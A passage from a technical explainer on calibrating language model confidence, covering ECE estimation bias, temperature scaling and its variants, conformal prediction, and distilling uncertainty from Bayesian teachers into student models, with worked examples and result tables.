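Measuring the corrected model's calibration requires new labeled examples, because the correction has already adapted to the ones used for fitting. Sampling error biases the measured ECE upward. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 test questions, which fall into ten bins of 100 with accuracy close to 80% in each. Chance alone produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 3 percentage points per bin, so the measured ECE is about 3 points even though the true value is zero. With 10,000 questions it would be about 1 point. Differences of a point or two between corrected models on small test sets are therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

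Kumar and colleagues studied a way to remove most of this bias. For each bin they subtract an estimate of the squared error that chance would produce:

$$(s - \hat{y}_s)^2 - \frac{\hat{y}_s(1-\hat{y}_s)}{n_s - 1}$$

Here $s$ is the model's confidence in the bin, $\hat{y}_s$ is the fraction of right answers and $n_s$ is the number of answers. For 100 answers at 80% accuracy, the subtracted term is 0.0016, or 0.04 squared. Meteorologists had used this estimator before, and Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of labels it needs grows with $\sqrt{B}$, compared with $B$ for the usual estimate.

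Binning can also understate the calibration error of scaling methods, because their confidences vary continuously and errors within a bin can cancel. Kumar and colleagues applied Platt scaling to an ImageNet classifier using 20,000 images and measured the calibration error on 25,000 others. The error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but was at least twice that with finer bins. Histogram binning and the hybrid do not have this problem, since they output only a limited set of values, each of which can be tested.

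### What one temperature cannot repair

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of every answer, and a temperature below 1 raises it. A single temperature therefore cannot correct confidence errors that differ between kinds of question.

Suppose the model in the worked example answers equal numbers of history and law questions, and its margin is always 4. It gets 95% of the history questions right and 65% of the law questions. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the fitted temperature is again 2.89 and every answer gets a confidence of 0.80. The ECE over all the questions is zero, but the model is underconfident by 15 points on history and overconfident by 15 points on law. Separate temperatures of 1.36 for history and 6.46 for law would correct both errors and lower the NLL from 0.50 to 0.42. Using separate temperatures requires knowing each question's subject and having enough labels for each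 subject. A developer with 1,000 labels in total, split equally, would fit each temperature on only 500.

The multilingual study *Beyond the Final Layer* found this problem in language models. It fitted corrections on large held-out sets: 15,000 questions from MMMLU, an exam benchmark in 15 languages, and 12,000 from Belebele, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Each correction was fitted on all the languages together. The table gives the average ECE across languages, in percentage points.

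| Model and benchmark | Uncorrected | One temperature | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, MMMLU | 24.39 | 15.40 | 9.15 |
| Aya, Belebele | 15.73 | 10.66 | 8.33 |
| LLaMA3, MMMLU | 22.44 | 23.35 | 20.23 |
| LLaMA3, Belebele | 17.68 | 17.63 | 11.09 |

Aya was overconfident in every language, so a single temperature moved its confidence in the right direction for all of them. LLaMA3's calibration errors were more mixed. On exam questions, its average confidence was 59% and its accuracy 61% in English, compared with 24% and 43% in Japanese. A temperature low enough to correct its confidence in Japanese would make it overconfident in English.

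Sampling error cannot explain LLaMA3's poor result, because 15,000 labels are enough to estimate one temperature very precisely. Fitting a separate temperature for each language might not be enough either. In Bengali, LLaMA3's average confidence of 34.6% almost matched its accuracy of 35.2%, but its ECE was 24.9 points because its confidence was too high on some questions and too low on others. No temperature can raise confidence on one group while lowering it on the other.

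The researchers got much better results by also changing where the confidence came from. Their method, LACE, averages predictions from several of the model's intermediate layers, selected separately for each language. This reduced ECE on MMMLU to 5.96 points for LLaMA3 and 11.42 for Aya, and adding a temperature for each language reduced it further, to 4.34 and 4.88. LACE used 1,000 labels per language. The layers selected with 500 labels overlapped by 88% with those selected with all 1,000, but with 100 labels the overlap fell to 51%. The test compared only the selected layers, so it does not show how much calibration worsens with fewer labels.

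### Temperatures that depend on the question or the task

Another remedy is to predict the temperature from the question, as *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie and colleagues, 2024) proposed. A small additional network takes the language model's internal activations and outputs a temperature for each word fragment the model is about to produce. The language model stays frozen. In principle, the correction can lower confidence more on law answers than on history answers without anyone sorting the questions by subject. But the additional network has many weights to fit, so it needs far more labelled text than a single temperature does.

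Thermometer, which Shen and colleagues introduced the same year, is designed for tasks with no labels. It still depends on held-out labels, but they come from various other tasks, whose labelled questions are used to train its additional network. For a new task, the network predicts a temperature for each of a set of unlabelled questions, and the average becomes the temperature for the task. This can work only if overconfidence is accompanied by the same activations on the new task as on the old ones.

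In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train the model's weights together with the correction. Their method, CALM, gives every word fragment $y$ in the vocabulary its own multiplier $d_y$ and shift $l_y$, which change its logit from $z_y$ to $d_y z_y + l_y$. CALM fits the weights to the training labels through these adjusted logits. At the same time, it chooses the multipliers and shifts to spread predictions on held-out questions as evenly as possible over the options, as long as the weights still fit the training labels.

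Spreading out the predictions requires held-out questions but not their labels. It can only lower confidence, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it could lower it too much. The learning rates help determine how much confidence falls, and the team chose them by comparing measured ECE, which does require labels.

The CALM experiments used four models that developers had trained further on human preferences. In the matched condition, 2,000 training questions, 1,000 calibration questions and 2,000 test questions all came from the same multiple-choice collection. Plain temperature scaling used half of the calibration data to fit the temperature. In the mismatched condition, the methods used Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses, and were then tested on the same kind of multiple-choice questions. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

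| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature, matched | CALM, matched | Temperature, mismatched | CALM, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8 | 2.2 | 17.5 | 25.1 | 10.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 25.3 | 27.4 | 8.2 |

With matched data, plain temperature scaling was better on all four models, two of them by a wide margin. With mismatched data, CALM was better on three of the four. Plain scaling did worse there because it fitted the wrong temperatures. Llama's, for example, was 2.18 on the matched questions but 0.53 on the mismatched ones, which made an already overconfident model more confident.

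The mismatched comparison may understate how well temperature scaling works in ordinary use. Jin and colleagues left another method out of the comparison because, they say, multiple-choice questions made from Alpaca have trivially wrong alternatives. If the temperatures were fitted on such questions, low values are unsurprising, since a model appears underconfident on questions that are easy for it.

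CALM's results also vary more between runs than the table suggests. Over three runs in the mismatched condition, Mistral's ECE averaged 14.9 points (standard deviation 12.1) and Llama's averaged 11.0 (standard deviation 8.5). In the run shown in the table, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, whereas temperature scaling cannot lower accuracy.

### Fitting a temperature without labels

SupportCal, a method from Luo and colleagues, fits a single temperature on held-out questions without labels. It applies to a model made by training a base model further to follow instructions, and chooses the temperature that brings the trained model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's. This relies on the base model being well calibrated, as Luo and colleagues generally found.

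When the two models choose different answers to a question, the base model gives the trained model's answer a low probability, which pulls the temperature up even if that answer is right. An earlier method discarded these questions, but that loses much of the data, since the median disagreement rate was 29% on medical exam questions and 47% on mathematics questions. SupportCal keeps these questions but gives them less weight when the base model, or other base models of similar size, give the trained model's answer a low probability.

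Luo and colleagues used 30% of each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing. Average ECE fell from 31.9 to 5.1 points over twelve models on the medical questions, and from 26.4 to 5.7 points over seven models on the mathematics questions. They compared their method only with label-free ones, so the results don't show how close it comes to a temperature fitted on labels. The method is also a doubtful choice for a model that has learned a new task from scratch, because if the base model is close to guessing, copying its confidence will make the more accurate fine-tuned model underconfident.

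### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses held-out labels to produce a set of options that is guaranteed to contain the true answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. It does not guarantee calibrated confidence. The developer computes a score for each of $n$ held-out questions, usually one minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. The threshold $q$ is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ when the scores are sorted in increasing order, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. For a new question, the set contains every option whose own score is at most $q$. If $q$ is 0.8 and the model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, the set contains A and B, whose scores are 0.36 and 0.76.

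The guarantee is

$$P(\text{true answer is in the set}) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

and it follows from exchangeability. If the new question is exchangeable with the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any position among the $n+1$ scores, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most $\alpha$. The argument makes no assumption about the model, which can be badly calibrated. It does require that the model did not train on the held-out questions and that new questions come from the same source.

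A weak model needs larger sets to meet the guarantee. In the worked example, the model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.982 on every question and is right on 80% of them, so a set with only that option would contain the true answer 80% of the time. To guarantee 90%, the method has to include both options on every question. Those sets meet the guarantee but are useless because they rule out neither option.

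A 90% guarantee needs at least 9 labels, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. The guarantee holds on average over possible held-out sets, so the coverage from any one set varies. At a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about 2 percentage points with 200 labels and 1 point with 1,000. The guarantee also averages over questions, so 90% coverage overall can combine 98% on history with 82% on law. Correcting this imbalance takes labelled examples of each kind of question.

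## How is uncertainty distilled from the training data?

Distillation softens a model's confidence by training it to copy softened answers. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a student network to copy a teacher, which could be a larger network or the average of several. They wanted the accuracy of many networks while running only one. In a speech recognizer, averaging ten networks raised accuracy on short frames of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%, and a single student reached 60.8%. In *Bayesian Dark Knowledge*, Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues (2015) used a Bayesian teacher because they also wanted reliable probabilities. Vejendla, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to large language models in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation via Distillation of Bayesian Large Language Models*. The February 2026 revision of that paper is *Dist2ill*,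 by Zhao and colleagues.

Korattikara and colleagues sampled weights by adding random noise to every training update. The noise keeps the weights moving among settings that fit the data and the prior reasonably well, and those settings are the samples. On handwritten digits, ordinary training gave an error rate of 1.54% and a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.061. The teacher reached 1.27% and 0.042, and the student 1.31% and 0.050. The student kept 86% of the teacher's improvement in accuracy but only 57% of its improvement in NLL, which suggests that the probabilities were harder to copy than the answers. The experiment set aside 10,000 of the 60,000 labelled training digits for tuning, so it doesn't show that training data alone are enough.

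### Building a Bayesian teacher from the training set

Bayes' rule gives each setting of the weights $W$ a probability proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the training labels. The result is the posterior, $P(W \mid D)$, where $D$ is the training set. The teacher's prediction is an average over the posterior, which $N$ weight samples approximate:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \int P(y \mid x, W)\,P(W \mid D)\,dW \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(y \mid x, W_n)$$

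Computing the exact posterior of a language model is infeasible, so *BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) approximates it during fine-tuning. Vejendla and colleagues use the resulting model as their teacher.

BLoB turns each entry of LoRA's matrix $A$ into a normal distribution with its own mean $M_{ij}$ and standard deviation $\Omega_{ij}$, while $B$ stays an ordinary matrix. LoRA sets $B$ to zero at first so the model starts out identical to the pretrained one. If the entries of $B$ were random too, the product $BA$ would fluctuate from the start, and training would need an impractical number of samples to average out the noise. Keeping $B$ deterministic also roughly halves the extra memory.

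Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

$$F = -\,\mathbb{E}_{A \sim q}\bigl[\log P(D \mid A, B)\bigr] + \text{KL}\bigl[q(A)\,\|\,P(A)\bigr]$$

Here $q$ is the distribution that BLoB is learning and $P(A)$ is the prior. The first term is the NLL of all the training labels, averaged over random draws of $A$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. The prior gives every entry of $A$ a mean of zero and a standard deviation $\sigma_p$, so it is centred on the pretrained model. Apart from a constant, each entry adds this penalty:

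$$\frac{M_{ij}^2 + \Omega_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \log \Omega_{ij}$$

The penalty is lowest when $M_{ij}$ is zero and $\Omega_{ij}$ equals $\sigma_p$, so it pulls the means towards the pretrained model and widens narrow distributions. The first term counteracts this by fitting the training labels. It keeps an entry's standard deviation small if a small change to that entry would make many training answers wrong. If the answers hardly depend on the entry, its standard deviation can grow towards $\sigma_p$ with little effect on that term. The fitted distribution is therefore wide where the training examples don't determine the weights.

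At each training step, BLoB draws random noise $E$, sets $A = M + \Omega \circ E$ (where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries), computes the loss on a batch, and adjusts $M$, $\Omega$ and $B$. Wang and colleagues speed this up by using different noise for each example in the batch. They also write each standard deviation in $\Omega$ as the square of a trainable number, which makes very small standard deviations grow faster.

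Laplace-LoRA, a Bayesian method from Yang and colleagues, fits a distribution around the weights after ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the result depend on the weights that ordinary training found. Their method, BLoB, adds noise to the weights throughout training, which discourages weights that fit the labels only at very precise values.

As with Laplace-LoRA, the teacher's confidence still depends on how widely the developer spreads the prior, which $\sigma_p$ controls here.

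### Why averaging lowers confidence

On a two-option question, each weight sample gives a margin between the two logits, which the softmax turns into a probability. A positive margin favours option A. The table shows two questions, and on each the margins from three weight samples average 4.

| Margins | Probabilities of A | Average probability | Probability at the average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
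| 3, 4, 5 | 0.953, 0.982, 0.993 | 0.976 | 0.982 |
| −2, 4, 10 | 0.119, 0.982, 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.982 |

Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a margin of 10 raises the average probability barely more than a margin of 4 does, while a margin of −2 lowers it a lot. The average is close to what a single model would give when the samples roughly agree, and much lower when they disagree.

Temperature scaling gives these two questions the same confidence if it uses only a single model with a margin of 4 on both. At the temperature of 2.89 from the earlier worked example, that confidence is 0.80. Averaging corrects different questions by different amounts, without needing labels for the type of question, such as history or law. But it helps only if the samples disagree more on the questions the model tends to get wrong. If every sample gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.98, the average is also 0.98.

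Vejendla and colleagues tested BLoB with Llama-3.1-8B. On Winogrande-small, averaging ten BLoB samples gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.9 percentage points, compared with 15.4 for a single model that used BLoB's mean weights. Averaging also gave the lower ECE on the other five datasets. Much of BLoB's benefit therefore comes from averaging, whose effect the student has to reproduce in a single pass.

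### Training the student

The procedure for multiple-choice questions has four steps:

1. Train a BLoB teacher on the training set.
2. For each training question, draw 100 weight samples from the teacher, average their probabilities, and save the result.
3. Train an ordinary LoRA student of rank 8 for 10,000 steps, with 16 questions in each, to match the saved averages. Phase out the true labels over the first 1,000 steps.
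4. In use, run the student once per question.

The experiments use only ten samples when the teacher itself answers test questions. The developer computes the training targets just once, so using 100 samples is practical and makes the targets less noisy. If the standard deviation of a question's probabilities across samples is 0.15, the standard error of their average is 0.047 with ten samples and 0.015 with 100.

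The loss is the KL divergence from the teacher's averaged probabilities $p$ to the student's probabilities $q$:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Suppose three teacher samples give the true answer to a two-option question probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.85, which average to 0.80. If the student gives it 0.98, the loss is

$$0.80\log\frac{0.80}{0.98} + 0.20\log\frac{0.20}{0.02} = 0.30.$$

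The loss is zero when the student's probability, $q$, equals the target, $p$ = 0.80. At $q$ = 0.98, the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's margin is $q - p$ = 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18, so a training update lowers the margin. If the target were the true label, the derivative would be 0.98 − 1 = −0.02, so the update would raise the margin, and later updates would keep pushing the probability towards 1.

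Korattikara and colleagues trained the student alongside the teacher, using one new sample of the teacher's weights at each step instead of saved averages. The target is the same because the part of the KL loss that depends on the student is linear in the teacher's probabilities. Averaging the loss over many samples therefore gives the student the same gradient as computing the loss once against the averaged probabilities.

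#### Moving from true labels to teacher targets

During the first 1,000 steps, the student's loss mixes the teacher's targets with the true labels. At step $t$ it is

$$L_t = \alpha_t\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + (1-\alpha_t)\,(-\log q_y), \qquad \alpha_t = \min\left(\frac{t}{1000},\,1\right),$$

where $q_y$ is the student's probability for the true answer. For each question, this has the same effect as training on a blended target that gives the true answer a probability of $\alpha_t p_y + (1-\alpha_t)$. In the example, the target starts at 1, falls to 0.90 at step 500, reaches 0.80 at step 1,000 and stays there for the remaining 9,000 steps.

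Vejendla and colleagues introduced this schedule because training on the teacher's probabilities from the start can be unstable. It may be hard for a single set of weights to reproduce an average over many sets. The student therefore first learns which answer to choose and then how confident to be.

*Bayesian Dark Knowledge* tested distillation on a toy problem with 20 training points, measuring each model's KL divergence from a very accurate approximation to the Bayesian prediction. The divergence was 0.246 for an ordinary network, 0.031 for a student of the same size, and 0.009 for a student with a second hidden layer, close to the teacher's 0.007. The smaller student had only 40 parameters, so limited capacity may be less of a problem for a language model with millions of trainable parameters.

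Training also has to stop using the true labels eventually. Hinton and colleagues kept a label term throughout training because it improved accuracy, and in their speech experiment it had a relative weight of 0.5. In the example above, permanently giving the labels half the weight would leave the student's target at 0.90 instead of 0.80. Vejendla and colleagues warn that long training with a fixed mixture could make the student overconfident for this reason.

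After step 1,000, the student learns from the teacher even when the teacher is wrong. If the teacher gives the true answer a probability of 0.30, the student's target for that answer is 0.30.

The student sees 160,000 questions in 10,000 steps, counting repeats. That would be 250 passes over the 640 examples of Winogrande-small, or 125 with the paraphrased questions that Vejendla and colleagues added to their four smaller datasets. With true labels, this repetition would drive the student's confidence towards 1. A student that memorizes the teacher's targets still gives 0.80 where the teacher gave 0.80, though its confidence on new questions could be wrong.

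### Choosing the loss

Vejendla and colleagues compared the KL loss with two alternatives. Reverse KL swaps the roles of teacher and student, and total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. All three are zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly, but they differ in how strongly they correct an overconfident student. The table uses the same example, with the teacher at 0.80 and the student at 0.98.

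| Loss | Formula | Value | Derivative with respect to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$ | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Reverse KL | $\sum_k q_k\log(q_k/p_k)$ | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum_k\lvert p_k-q_k\rvert$ | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The KL loss pushes the student's margin down about nine times as hard as total variation does. If the teacher gives an option 0.80, the derivative of KL rises to 0.20 as the student's probability for that option approaches 1, while the derivatives of reverse KL and total variation shrink to zero. When the student is confidently wrong and gives the same option only 0.02, the size of the derivative is 0.78 for KL but 0.02 for total variation.

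The losses also differ when the student cannot distinguish between several questions and so gives them all the same probability. Suppose the teacher gives option A probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50 on three such questions. The KL loss is lowest when the student gives the mean, 0.80. Reverse KL is lowest at 0.88, and total variation at the median, 0.95. If the teacher's probabilities are right, A is correct 80% of the time, so only the KL loss leads to calibrated confidence.

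The table gives the students' ECE on test questions in percentage points.

| Dataset | KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 9.24 | 13.23 | 28.52 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4.76 | 5.10 | 7.43 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.49 | 2.38 | 26.15 |
| Winogrande-medium | 2.37 | 3.52 | 4.64 |
| OpenBookQA | 2.55 | 2.70 | 3.21 |
| BoolQ | 2.34 | 2.78 | 14.77 |

On Winogrande-small, the student trained with total variation collapsed to 51.4% accuracy, barely above chance, while the student trained with KL reached 77.6%. During the collapse, ECE and NLL on the training set kept falling, so monitoring them would not have revealed the problem. Total variation does very little to correct a student that has become confidently wrong, which may explain why this one did not recover.

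Total variation was also unstable on ARC-Easy and BoolQ. Accuracy on ARC-Easy averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 29.7 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed.

The case for KL over reverse KL is weaker. KL had the lower ECE on five of the six datasets, but by about a point or less on four of them, and reverse KL was better by two points on ARC-Easy. The largest difference, on Winogrande-small, is uncertain because the revised paper lists the KL student's ECE as 9.24 in its table but 13.00 in its discussion, and the latter is close to reverse KL's 13.23.

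### Evidential distillation

An ordinary student learns only the average of the teacher's samples, so it loses the information about how much they disagreed. If every sample gives two options a probability of 0.5 each, the teacher consistently predicts a toss-up. On another question, half the samples might give option A 0.99 and the other half 0.01. The average is again 0.5, but each sample is nearly certain, and the uncertainty comes from the disagreement between them.

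Researchers call uncertainty that comes from the question or data aleatoric, and uncertainty about the right model epistemic. They measure both with entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. The entropy of the teacher's average splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n H(p_n)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n H(p_n)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

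Here $p_n$ is the prediction of sample $n$, and $\bar p$ is the average prediction. The total uncertainty is 0.69 for both questions. For the toss-up, all of it is aleatoric. For the question where the samples contradict each other, 0.06 is aleatoric and 0.64 is epistemic, which add up to 0.70 rather than 0.69 because of rounding.

Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, trained students to keep this distinction. Instead of a single set of probabilities, their student outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. For $K$ options it has $K$ positive parameters, which the student computes from its logits:

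$$\alpha_k = 1 + \log(1 + e^{z_k}), \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_k \alpha_k$$

The ratios of the parameters determine the student's probabilities, and the sum of the parameters, $\alpha_0$, determines how tightly the distribution concentrates around those probabilities. Parameters of 8 and 2 give the options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and so do parameters of 80 and 20. Going from 8 and 2 to 80 and 20 reduces the standard deviation around 0.8 from 0.12 to 0.04, and the epistemic part of the entropy from 0.046 to 0.005.

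The student's loss is the NLL of the teacher's individual predictions under this distribution:

$$L = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log \text{Dir}(p_n \mid \alpha)$$

Here $w_n$ is the weight of sample $n$. The more closely the predictions cluster, the larger $\alpha_0$ is. The student still needs only one pass, and its loss doesn't use the true labels.

#### Teachers and results

Nemani and colleagues tested two teachers built on Mistral-7B-Instruct. One was Laplace-LoRA with 10,000 weight samples. The other, Bayesian Prompt Ensembles (BayesPE), keeps the model's weights fixed and averages its answers to about 10 to 20 prompts that word the same request differently. BayesPE learns how much each prompt counts in the average from a small labelled validation set, so distilling from it still depends on held-out labels.

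The tasks were to classify Amazon reviews and film reviews (SST2) as positive or negative, to sort YouTube comments into two classes, and to assign Yahoo questions to ten topics. Each task had 10,000 training examples, except YouTube, which had 1,100. The table compares the Dirichlet student with an ordinary softmax student trained on the teacher's average. ECE is in percentage points.

| Teacher | Dataset | ECE, teacher | ECE, Dirichlet | ECE, softmax | NLL, Dirichlet | NLL, softmax |
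|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesPE | Amazon | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.132 | 0.138 |
| BayesPE | SST2 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.142 | 0.147 |
| BayesPE | YouTube | 3.1 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 0.294 | 0.279 |
| BayesPE | Yahoo | 19.4 | 4.2 | 12.3 | 1.385 | 1.780 |
| Laplace-LoRA | Amazon | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.105 | 0.107 |
| Laplace-LoRA | SST2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.118 |
| Laplace-LoRA | YouTube | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.176 | 0.182 |
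| Laplace-LoRA | Yahoo | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.788 | 0.772 |

With the Laplace-LoRA teacher, the two students' ECEs differed by less than a point on every dataset, and each student had the lower NLL on two of the four. With BayesPE, the Dirichlet student did better on three datasets but much worse on YouTube. Switching it to another of the teacher's prompts lowered its YouTube ECE from 9.7 to 4.8 points.

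Some students were better calibrated than their teachers, which accurate copying cannot explain. On Yahoo, the BayesPE teacher had an ECE of 19.4 points, while its Dirichlet student had an ECE of 4.2. Nemani and colleagues suggest that the form of the Dirichlet output and the rule for stopping training may be responsible. Every Dirichlet parameter is above 1, so a student choosing between two answers needs a parameter of at least 99 to give one of them a probability of 0.99, which makes extreme confidence harder to reach.

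Training stops when the NLL of the true training labels has not improved for five passes, and the version of the student with the lowest NLL is restored. The labels therefore influence the result even though the loss doesn't include them. If the student answers nearly all its training questions correctly, this rule favours more confident versions, just as fitting a temperature on the training set would.

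Nemani and colleagues also tried controlling $\alpha_0$ directly, using the Laplace-LoRA teacher. Pulling the student towards a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 1 raised ECE to between 5.3 and 15.7 points. Fixing $\alpha_0$ at five times the number of options lowered ECE on SST2 and YouTube but raised it on Amazon and Yahoo, each in a single run. When $\alpha_0$ is fixed, the student's output cannot reflect that the teacher's samples disagree more on some questions than on others.

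#### How well the student separates the two kinds of uncertainty

In another test, all the models learned only from Amazon reviews, with BayesPE as the teacher, and then classified texts from the other three datasets. Nemani and colleagues measured how often a text from another dataset had higher total entropy than an Amazon review, where a score of 0.5 is chance.

| Other dataset | Teacher | Dirichlet student | Softmax student |
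|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| YouTube | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Yahoo | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The Dirichlet student was the best at flagging unfamiliar texts, but the perfect score on Yahoo is partly an artefact of the number of classes. Entropy can reach 2.30 with ten topics but only 0.69 with two classes, which makes the two sets easier to separate. SST2 requires the same positive-or-negative judgement as the Amazon reviews, so higher uncertainty on SST2 is useful only if the student also makes more mistakes there.

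The student did not reproduce the teacher's split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. On YouTube comments, the teacher's average entropy was 0.17 aleatoric and 0.08 epistemic, while the student's was 0.57 and 0.03. The student's extra uncertainty was thus aleatoric, the kind that is supposed to come from the texts themselves, even though the model was unfamiliar with them.

The formula for the parameters may be part of the reason. It keeps every parameter above 1, so the epistemic part of a two-option student's entropy can never exceed 0.19, whatever the student's weights. To match the teacher's disagreement on the question where half its samples gave 0.99 and half gave 0.01, that part would have to be 0.64.

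## Does confidence learned on training examples carry over to new ones?

The confidence a student learns on its training questions can carry over to new ones, but two things can go wrong. The teacher may be more certain about questions it trained on than about new ones, in which case the student learns to be overconfident on new ones. The student may also match the teacher on the training questions but differ from it on others. Experiments suggest that this mismatch is substantial when the student trains on only a few hundred questions and shrinks as the number grows.

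### Teachers that remember their answers

A teacher that has memorized its training labels gives nearly all of them a probability close to 1, so its targets hardly differ from the labels. A student trained on these targets becomes about as overconfident as one trained on the labels.

Averaging over several sets of weights does not automatically solve this. Suppose a simple rule correctly answers 80% of the questions in some subject, and the other 20% are exceptions with no pattern. A flexible teacher can learn the rule and also memorize the exceptions in its training set. It should then be almost certain about every training question and have a confidence of 0.8 on new ones. The teacher is calibrated on both, but a student distilled on the training questions is trained only on targets close to 1. To produce a target of 0.8, the teacher has to learn the rule without memorizing the exceptions.

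A prior discourages the teacher from storing them. If every trained weight has a prior, BLoB's training objective $F$, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) plus the penalty for moving away from the prior, can never be lower than $-\log P(D)$. Here $P(D)$ is the probability that the model gives the training labels when it averages over the prior. For 640 two-option labels chosen by coin toss, no prior can beat chance on average:

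$$\mathbb{E}[F] \ge \mathbb{E}[-\log P(D)] \ge 640\log 2 \approx 444$$

A teacher that keeps its weights at the prior and gives every option a probability of 0.5 has an $F$ of 444. A teacher that memorizes random labels and gives each one a probability of 0.99 cuts the NLL to about 6, but its penalty must average at least 437, so memorizing them does not lower $F$ on average. Learning a rule that covers many questions can still lower $F$, because it may reduce the NLL by much more than it increases the penalty.

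The random noise that BLoB adds to the weights also softens the targets. If the margin between two logits averages 4 across weight samples, the average probability of the favored answer is about 0.97 when the margin's standard deviation is 1, about 0.87 when it is 3, and about 0.74 when it is 6. The noise therefore has to be nearly as large as the margin to make much difference, and training discourages that much noise.

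BLoB only partly protects against memorization. Its matrix $B$ has no prior, so changes to $B$ add nothing to the penalty and the bound above does not strictly apply. Multiplying the penalty by a small factor also makes it discourage memorization less. BLoB's normal distribution covers weights around a single solution, so all the sampled weights may encode the same memorized answers. In experiments by Vejendla and colleagues, the BLoB teacher's expected calibration error (ECE) on test questions was between 2.6 and 5.4 percentage points on five datasets, but 9.9 points on Winogrande-small, the smallest dataset.

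The memory problem does not arise if the teacher has never trained on the student's inputs. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) used distillation to pretrain language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. They trained the teacher and the student on different parts of a large text collection, so the student learned from the teacher's predictions on text the teacher had not seen.

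A developer with only a few hundred labelled questions could get a similar effect from cross-validation, by training several teachers and using each one to produce targets only for the questions it did not train on. The drawback is again the repeated fine-tuning.

### Finding inputs where an ensemble disagrees

The same problem affects ensembles, which are sets of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting weights. In 2019, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales proposed ensemble distribution distillation, which uses a Dirichlet output like the one in Nemani and colleagues' later work on language models. The student learns both the average of the ensemble's predictions and how widely they vary. But if every network in the ensemble has memorized the training set, they all give the training answers nearly the same high probability, which leaves little variation for the student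 to learn.

Nam and colleagues addressed this in 2021 by altering the training inputs so that the networks disagree on them. Suppose two networks both have a margin of 5 on a training image, so their average probability is 0.993. If a small change to the image leaves one margin at 5 and moves the other to −1, the average falls to 0.63. Training the student on the altered image teaches it to match the ensemble's lower confidence on similar images.

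Words can't be changed gradually the way pixel values can. The closest simple equivalent for text is to reword the question, although the rewordings are not deliberately chosen to produce disagreement.

### How many questions the student needs

Even with perfect targets, a student can learn the wrong confidence if it trains on too few questions. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) analyse a case where teacher and student are both linear regressions. If the teacher's outputs contain no noise, the student recovers the teacher's parameters exactly from any set of inputs large and varied enough to determine them. With 50 parameters, that takes at least 50 inputs. A LoRA student has millions of parameters, so many different settings of them can match 640 targets but give different confidence on new questions.

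Noise in the targets makes the student less accurate. Suppose each target is the average of $k$ teacher outputs whose noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and the student has $d$ parameters and $m$ training inputs. For linear regression, Cui and Pei's results imply that the average squared difference between student and teacher on new inputs is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{km}.$$

Doubling the number of inputs reduces this error as much as doubling the number of samples per input. Vejendla and colleagues already average 100 weight samples for each question, so the number of questions is more likely than noise in the targets to be the limit.

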